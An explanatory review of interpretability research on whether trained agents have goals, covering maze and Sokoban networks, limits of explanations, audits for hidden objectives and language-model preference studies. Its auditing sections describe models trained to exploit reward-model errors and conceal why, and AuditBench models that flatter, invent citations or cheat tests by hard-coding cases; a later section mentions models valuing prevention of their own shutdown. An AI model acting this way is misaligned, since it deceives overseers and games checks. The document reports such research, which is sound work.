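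The maze agents also had no awareness of being trained, so none of them could have pursued reward as a means to something else. Their histories can show that an old preference survives new training, but they add nothing to the arguments about simplicity and speed for deciding between fitness-seekers and schemers. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes the misaligned behaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

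## What did researchers find inside a network trained to solve mazes?

If behaviour and training history don't settle what an agent's goal is, researchers can look at how its network reaches a decision. One well-studied case is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to control a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region around that corner. Some of these agents still headed for the corner in new mazes, even though reaching it had not been enough to earn the reward during training.

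Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with a 5-by-5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a small picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes are up to 25 squares wide and have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares.

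### Cheese or corner?

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. In many of them the cheese lay on the way to the corner, so reaching it didn't show which of the two the agent preferred. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged and the cheese was outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. In the rest, it usually went to the corner but sometimes settled elsewhere.

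Three measurements helped to predict the choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these increased. A statistical model using all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it passed up cheese near the start that was only two squares off its path.

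The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the most surprising predictor, because only the number of steps would matter to a mouse that just wanted to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. The evidence for the straight-line effect is weaker than for the other two, partly because straight-line distance is closely correlated with the number of steps. When they compared 13 networks trained with different regions, the straight-line effect also vanished in three and reversed in one, while the other two effects had the same direction in all 13.

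Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation determines which one prevails. In the discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier blog post about the same work, one of the researchers argued that training had produced a corner-seeking tendency and a cheese-seeking tendency that only worked well together. The researcher reasoned that going to the corner region did not maximise reward in training, because a mouse that got there still had to find the cheese, and that training had therefore not simply picked one of several goals that each earned full reward.

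The same behaviour also roughly fits a single rule, "head for the corner and take any cheese close to it", which would have earned full reward in training. So the number of goals we count in an agent depends partly on how we describe them.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Each layer of the network turns the picture into a stack of grids, called channels. Each number in a grid is an activation. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues compared these channels across mazes with the cheese in different places. In eleven channels, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese.

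A network can contain information that it never uses, so the researchers tested whether these channels affected the mouse's choices. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the eleven channels, and pasted them into a run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, pasting from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and pasting from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

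Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore matter mainly because of the cheese's position, but the 11 per cent suggests that they carry something else as well. A second test measured the average change in the action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes:

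| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Even when the cheese was in the same place, swapping the cheese-tracking channels had more effect than swapping the others. We would not expect this if those channels carried only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. The average could also hide large changes at a few important squares.

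They then tried to steer the mouse by changing a single activation. In channel 55, one of the eleven, they set the activation corresponding to a chosen part of the maze to +5.5, far above its usual level. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per move, that the mouse would follow the direct route to a target square. The average is a geometric mean, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all eleven channels. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would have only about a 1 per cent chance of following a ten-move route without leaving it, although it could still reach the target later if it did.

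The edit worked best for squares near the route from the start to the top right corner and less reliably further away. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would draw the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

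### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

Another kind of edit changes all 32,768 activations in that layer. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times. Subtracting the second run's activations from the first's gives the "cheese vector". For example, if the activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1).

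They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. At the starting square, the subtraction exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares it may not, because the activations change as the mouse moves. Even so, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, which is odd if the vector represents how much the mouse wants cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Both results suggest that subtracting the vector hides cheese at a particular place from the mouse. In several mazes, the edited mouse behaved just like an unedited mouse in a maze without cheese, but in at least one other maze it did not, so this explanation is incomplete.

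Turner, who supervised the study, made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by taking the difference in activations between a normal maze and one with an extra corridor leading further into the top right corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

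Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector makes going to the corner a higher priority. But the two mazes used to make the vector have different walls, so it might instead make the network respond as if there were an open path. Turner also found that a top-right vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. This may be because the game draws small mazes in the middle of a larger block of wall, which puts their top-right corner near the centre of the picture. The vector would then mark a position in the picture rather than the corner of the maze.

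Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every network that went out of its way for cheese. The result for the 2-by-2 region was ambiguous because that agent rarely went out of its way for cheese.

### A desire for cheese or a belief about it?

The blog post described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why it was not simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, as a belief about the cheese's location should, whereas a desire for cheese should stay the same.

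One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, so changing where the mouse expects cheese is one way to change the motivation. They added that any motivation must ultimately be made of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. The channels also seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of location would not explain.

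The commenter agreed that motives must be made of simpler parts, but still saw a practical difference between editing beliefs and editing values. Editing a belief redirects a simple mouse, but an agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief unpredictably. Editing that agent's values might change its behaviour more reliably. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs would not be enough to control such an agent, and said the main aim was to understand how learned motives are built.

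Several results favour the belief reading. When Mini and colleagues pasted in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse often ignored the new location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. So the channels supply a location, and something else in the network affects how strongly the mouse responds to it. The failure of the added cheese vector also fits this reading, since strengthening the signal that cheese is present would have little effect on a mouse that already sees it.

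The interventions show that these channels help cause the mouse's choices. They cannot fully separate belief from desire, because in every maze the mouse's only use for the cheese's location was to go there. Suppose researchers trained a mouse to fetch cheese in green mazes and avoid it in red ones, then marked an empty square in a cheese-tracking channel. If the mouse approached that square in green mazes and avoided it in red ones, the channel would carry a location that the network can use for opposite purposes. If the mouse approached it in both, the channel would be more like an attraction.

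### Channels that point the way

A later analysis of the same network examined channels much closer to its output. Some seemed to indicate which way the mouse should go to reach the cheese. One had high activation when the route led up, and another when it led right.

These channels were reliable in mazes with cheese in the training region. When the "right" channel was high at a fork, the cheese was to the right and the mouse went right in 98 per cent of cases. When the channel was high but the cheese was outside that region, the mouse still went right in 98 per cent of cases, but it was heading for the cheese in only 33 per cent and for the corner in 65 per cent. Switching off the "up" channel in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent, so the channel had been hindering the mouse in those mazes.

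These results suggest that different parts of the network push the mouse towards different moves and that the final layers add up these effects. It remains unexplained why the channels point to the corner in some mazes. Someone who had studied only mazes like those in training would have labelled the "right" channel "the cheese is to the right". That label would have been wrong in the other mazes, where "get the cheese" also fails to describe the mouse's behaviour.

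All this work varied the walls, the size of the maze and the position of the cheese within the same game, with the same mouse and controls and cheese as the only reward. The activation edits therefore show how the network chooses between cheese and corner in such mazes, but not what would attract it in a different game. Training on a different spread of mazes might not produce the conflict between the two. One commenter expected that if the cheese had appeared in 25 squares scattered across the maze during training, the mouse would later have found it nearly everywhere.

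Corner-seeking also appeared in the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which had a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, so it does not depend on the original game's details. But the agents in that maze were newly trained, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether channel 55 would still track cheese in such a maze.

### How a Sokoban agent makes plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Two studies from 2025 examined networks that learned the game by trial and error. Unlike the maze network, these networks have a memory and process the board several times before each move.

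Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes, small models trained to extract a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a plan for the level, and the plan improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

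They also edited the agent's plan in levels with a short and a long route. They marked the short route as one the agent would never take, and the first step of the long route as one it would. The agent then took the long route and still solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. The equivalent edit to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. We would expect the agent to solve the level by another route if the path was only a means to that end.

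Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such plans form. They found channels that correspond to directions, so a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. The network starts short stretches of path at the boxes and the targets, then extends them a few squares at a time until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

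The researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to get the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They did this by strengthening the connections that extend paths. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network's internal evaluation of paths with its training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but the activations that determine which path it takes do not reflect path length. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of the shorter path meet sooner, before the longer path has formed. They used this to make the agent take the longer route. An observer who saw only the agent's usual choices would naturally infer that it values short routes.

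Looking inside the network distinguished two explanations that its ordinary behaviour did not. The findings also complicate the distinction between belief and desire, because the same activations represent what the agent is going to do and help determine which option it prefers. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

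The two studies tested the agent's planning more than its goal. Boxes and targets were always present, and neither study made the agent choose between the targets and something else that might attract it, as the maze experiments did with the cheese and the corner. The agent may want boxes on targets in general, or it may have a planning method that only starts when it sees Sokoban's boxes and targets.

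In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Filan (2025) asked Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban studies, why the Sokoban agent seemed more unified than the maze mouse. Garriga-Alonso attributed this to differences between the games. In the mazes, going up and right often leads to the cheese, and the mouse can correct a wrong turn. Mistakes in Sokoban have much worse consequences, so training favours agents that plan towards solving the level. Garriga-Alonso still thought it highly likely that trained networks contain other drives, such as a drive to go right, and that researchers might yet find some in the Sokoban agent.

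## Does an explanation of an agent's internals hold outside the environment where it was found?

Researchers have to run a network on some set of inputs to study its internals, and they usually check their explanation on inputs of the same kind. In the cheese maze, a channel that pointed to the cheese in familiar mazes often pointed to the corner in others. Such changes limit what interpretability can show about an agent's general goal, which has to account for behaviour in environments that nobody has observed.

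### Mechanisms that stay silent

Suppose the agent in the original corridor has a network with two units. One always pushes it to the right with a strength of 1. The other pushes it to the left with a strength of 2 when the coin is on its left, and otherwise does nothing. In the original corridor the coin is never on the agent's left, so the left-pushing unit's activation is always zero. A researcher could record every activation in every run, delete each unit in turn, and find that deleting the left-pushing unit changes nothing. The obvious explanation, that the agent always goes right, fully accounts for what happens in the original corridor, but the agent would turn round if the coin were on its left.

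*Unidentifiability* therefore applies to internals as well as to behaviour. *SIFT* (2026), a paper about checking language models' written reasoning, includes a proof that if two mechanisms respond identically to a fixed set of interventions, no test based only on those responses can distinguish them. A new intervention might distinguish them. For example, forcing the left-pushing unit to activate would turn the agent round even in the original corridor. But the researcher would have to think to try this, and the result would show what the unit does but not what normally activates it.

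*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) may describe a real case. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In training, the valid strings were properly nested, like (()), and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking how they were nested. The researchers then tested the networks on strings like )(, where the two rules disagree.

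Some networks followed neither rule on the new strings and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong and every network was at least 99 per cent accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. As evidence, they found that other networks seemed to follow the same shortcut at one stage of training.

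An explanation can also leave out mechanisms that run on familiar inputs but rarely matter. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task. In one task, the early language model GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit for this task by hand. The circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those the model got wrong.

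The circuit gave the correct name in the rest of the cases where the model erred. It was a good account of how the model does the task but a poor one of why it sometimes fails. On a fresh set of prompts, restoring some of the omitted parts raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on the model's correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

### How a small shift can expose a bad explanation

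The model erred on only 225 of the 26,000 fresh prompts, so its errors barely affected the circuit's overall agreement with it. They would matter much more in an environment where such prompts were common. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this kind of change in environment. The theorem compares a true model with a simpler model built from an explanation, using a loss that measures each one's prediction error.

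The theorem makes three assumptions. The loss has a fixed maximum, the two models' average losses on familiar inputs differ by no more than a small amount ε, and there is some region of inputs where the explanation's loss is higher by an average of at least δ. Suppose a share λ of the inputs in a new environment comes from that region and the rest are drawn as before. The explanation's loss there exceeds the true model's by at least

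λδ − ε

For the circuit, we can treat GPT-2 as the true model and count a loss of 1 whenever the circuit gives a different name from GPT-2. If the region is the set of prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, δ is about 0.85 and ε is about 0.012. In an environment that draws a fifth of its prompts from this region, the circuit would differ from GPT-2 on at least 0.2 × 0.85 − 0.012, or about 16 per cent, of prompts, compared with about 1 per cent of familiar prompts.

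The theorem assumes that a bad region exists, but it doesn't establish whether the agent will ever face more inputs from it. It also covers only regions that come up at least occasionally among the familiar inputs. The coin is never on the agent's left in the original corridor, so an explanation that matches perfectly on familiar inputs could be wrong by any amount when the coin is on the left.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured such mismatches. They simplified transformers in ways that researchers often use to interpret them, then compared the simplified versions with the originals. In their main task, a network had to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, it had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. It did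 this by computing lists of 32 numbers for each position and comparing the current position's list with those of earlier positions.

Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists, using training examples to decide what to keep. With as few as four numbers per list, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably. The compressed lists seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the new patterns required.

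Another simplification made the network use only the earlier position that matched best. The simplified network agreed closely with the original on new patterns, but not on brackets nested more than ten deep. On those, the original got about 75 per cent right and the simplified network did slightly better, so someone relying on the simplified network would have expected the original to generalise better than it does.

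Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they had trained to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no discernible gap on Java with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest when a network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. When the researchers simplified one component that seems to copy such words, agreement with the original fell to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages.

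Building an explanation from more varied inputs might help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that simplification can still remove a faint feature that matters for generalisation. They compare this with research on the retina, which scientists long tested with simple bars and grids. Those patterns could never have revealed that some cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time, so we don't know how large the gaps would be in a big language model.

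### The weights stay the same

One reply is that a network has the same weights in every environment, so a mechanism that never activates in the original corridor can still be found in them. In the two-unit network, a researcher could work out from the weights that the left-pushing unit responds to a coin on the left, without seeing it respond. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this with Sokoban when they used what they had learned about a network trained on small boards to make it solve a much larger one.

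This information is difficult to extract from millions or billions of weights. Anyone with the weights can run the network in any environment they can simulate, but each run shows its behaviour in only one environment. There is some evidence that studying weights directly makes explanations more general. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that adding an analysis of weights made descriptions of a network's features less sensitive to the size and make-up of the dataset used to produce them.

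Internal evidence from familiar inputs can also predict behaviour on new ones. Li and colleagues searched their bracket networks for parts that tracked whether a string was properly nested, using only familiar strings, on which both rules give the same answers. Networks with such parts were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 networks that turned statements into questions.

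However, these parts did not always help produce the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues disabled the networks' selective attention to particular brackets, networks with one kind of nesting-tracking part got worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, while networks with another kind got better. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so a researcher who ran the test only on familiar strings might have concluded that these parts didn't matter.

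Like Brown and Young's forecasts for maze agents, the prediction relied on data from many similar networks whose behaviour in the new setting was already known.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a language model's internals to detect when an explanation of them no longer applied. In one of their five tasks, the model judged whether a price lay between two limits, and the researchers knew which activations carried the comparison in ordinary prompts. They then made irrelevant changes to the prompts, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. To check whether the model still used the same mechanism, they copied those activations from a changed prompt into runs on ordinary prompts. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the changed prompt, they predicted that its answer to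 the changed prompt was correct.

On unfamiliar inputs, this method separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods did, by an average of 13.84 per cent on a standard measure. Because it has to run the model on the new prompt, it could warn that an explanation is failing but could not predict behaviour in a situation nobody has thought of.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that an explanation checked only on the inputs used to find it can create an illusion of understanding. They want researchers to test explanations under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break any shortcut that could produce the same behaviour. This suggests a more modest use for interpretability, helping researchers choose which environments to try next. A researcher who noticed the left-pushing unit but wasn't sure what it did would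 have a reason to test the agent with a coin on its left.

### Does an agent want what it can locate?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes of its internals. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, received each grid as text, with instructions to reach a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations.

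The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for simpler linear probes on 11-by-11 grids. They labelled the true goal square as the goal in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but often gave nearby squares the same label. The square they rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on 15-by-15 grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes' overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but the model's next move became easier to decode.

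These decoded maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, although some of these would match by chance. But overall the model's moves fit the real grid better, with about 87 per cent optimal there, compared with about 82 per cent on the decoded grid.

None of this shows that the model wants to reach the goal square. A model told to avoid that square would also need to know where it was. The probes could also locate walls, though less reliably, and that isn't evidence that the model wants to reach walls. The goal's location came from the prompt, so the probes found at most the target of the current task, not a general goal such as doing what the prompt asks.

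*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of evidence supports, using the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal but may play no part in the decision. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they do affect refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that they are the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the edit would work on new kinds of request.

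By this standard, the evidence from the grid worlds is mostly of the weaker kind. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position the probes had read, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the description comes close to giving the model a different grid, so that result does little to identify a mechanism for pursuing goals.

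The tests with a useless key came closer to showing a tendency that the model already had. With no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another test, where one of two equally short routes to the goal had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

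The probes would not have revealed this attraction, because the researchers had trained them to label squares as agent, goal, wall, open or padding, with no label for a key. The agent's behaviour revealed it, and researchers could now train a new probe to look for its source.

### Audits with a known answer

To test whether tools for examining an agent's internals can uncover its goal, researchers need agents whose goals they already know. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team gave a language model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it.

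The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. We would expect this if the model had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, but not if it had learned only 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained the model not to admit why it behaved this way.

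Three of the four teams found the objective, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data. The others found the documents about reward models, which gave them the whole list of errors. The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with worrying behaviour and searched through the features that became active.

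Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the prompt worked just as well as the tool, which had seemed to extract a secret from the model. The tool had a clearer advantage when the search started from odd behaviour, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

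Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. An AI investigator, rather than a human team, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool.

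With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools changed how the investigator prompted the model. When another AI supplied varied prompts, having the model continue raw text raised success to 58.0 per cent, having it write the user's next message raised it to 53.2 per cent, and forcing it to begin its reply with chosen words raised it to 51.6 per cent. The tools made no real difference when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

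Tools that read or edited activations did less well, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers trained the models to hide the behaviour, some using only replies that didn't reveal it and others also using confessions marked as bad examples.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
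|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Almost none |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | 3.8 points worse |

Extra information can reduce success by distracting the investigator. One tool edited activations to make the model more honest, but the edited models often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator followed up these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In other cases, the investigator had a useful clue but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

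Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator find the right test. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With one of these models, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, whose features led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompting tools each led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues think that how well a tool is adapted for the investigator matters as much as the underlying technique, and that adaptation may matter less as investigators improve.

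Failing to find anything is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that finds such behaviours 58 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 30 per cent. For models that had learned from conversations and from both good and bad examples, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance would fall to about 44 per cent.

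### Planted behaviours and unplanned goals

Goals that nobody planned may be harder to find than these implanted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they implanted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations. A goal that develops over the whole of training might be spread more widely.

The training data of a model with a planted behaviour also contains descriptions or demonstrations of that behaviour, and several successful tools worked by recovering them. Having the model continue raw text worked especially well on models that had learned from documents. Another tool had the model write the user's messages. When it was used on a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, the users the model invented claimed to work at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour. In the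 auditing game, the documents about reward models revealed the objective. But the CoinRun agent's training data contained no description of a goal of running right. It contained only levels with a coin at the end, so searching it would have suggested the intended goal.

Grading an audit is also harder when nobody knows the answer in advance. The 56 models may have had quirks before the extra training, and an investigator that found one of these unplanned behaviours would have had its guess counted as wrong.

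## Do language models' preferences carry over from one context to another?

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours that their auditors looked for, but ordinary language models have preferences that nobody deliberately gave them. When researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, its answers often fit a single ranking.

A language model's ranking of outcomes can have three properties. It is consistent if the model's answers within one test fit together. It is stable if it stays the same when the model is doing something else, such as writing a news article. It influences action if the model behaves differently to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A ranking can be consistent without being stable or influencing action, but a general goal would need all three properties.

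### Turning choices into a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and in both orders, because some models always answer "A", or always "B", when they have no preference.

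They then fitted a utility scale to each model's answers. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap of zero into a probability of one half. If both variances are 0.5, for example, a gap of 1 means that the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

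No scale can fit the preferences of a model that prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The scale also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put pages of unrelated software logs before them. The researchers also asked freer questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

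Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and that developers should try to change these values directly instead of only training models to give acceptable answers. Their evidence for consistency is strong, but consistency alone is not a demanding test, since Brown and Young's small maze agents also made choices that mostly fitted a single scale. The evidence for stability is weaker. Software logs are unrelated to kayaks or poverty, so they give a model no reason to answer differently, and a model that names a painting is still answering a question about preferences.

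### What is a life worth in a Reddit post?

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* concern exchange rates, which are the amounts of two goods that a model values equally. The researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good. If a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives saved, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives, then saving ten American lives has the same utility as saving one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o.

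Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such results hold when the model is doing a task. They embedded the choices in the task of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the answers with those to a neutral question. The model reasoned briefly within its task before choosing A or B. Across two experiments, they collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models.

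One experiment compared rankings of 50 outcomes across contexts, including deaths averted in seven parts of the world, sums of money, animals saved and the prevention of the model's own shutdown. The order stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. A high correlation is easy to get when the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and gaining a dollar, because these are easy to put in roughly the same order twice. About 61 per cent of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

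Some of these changes affected comparisons that matter for safety. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates also changed between contexts, though Trhlik and colleagues calculated them differently. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the rate is 2. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 3 and 0.6, the rate is 5, or 2.5 times as high. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

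This doesn't mean that a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would become about 25 to one, because that rate compares numbers of lives, not utilities. A ratio of utilities also becomes very unstable when one of them is close to zero, and the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if only noise separates them. Averaged over pairs of contexts, the median shift was smaller, at 1.55-fold.

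Noise is unlikely to explain everything, however. In the other experiment, models compared 15 countries on traits such as which "has better vibes" or "is more democratic". For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing how randomly the model picks its words. All five models also shifted towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when answering the neutral question. The neutral question is therefore another context, and its answers are not an average of those given in other contexts.

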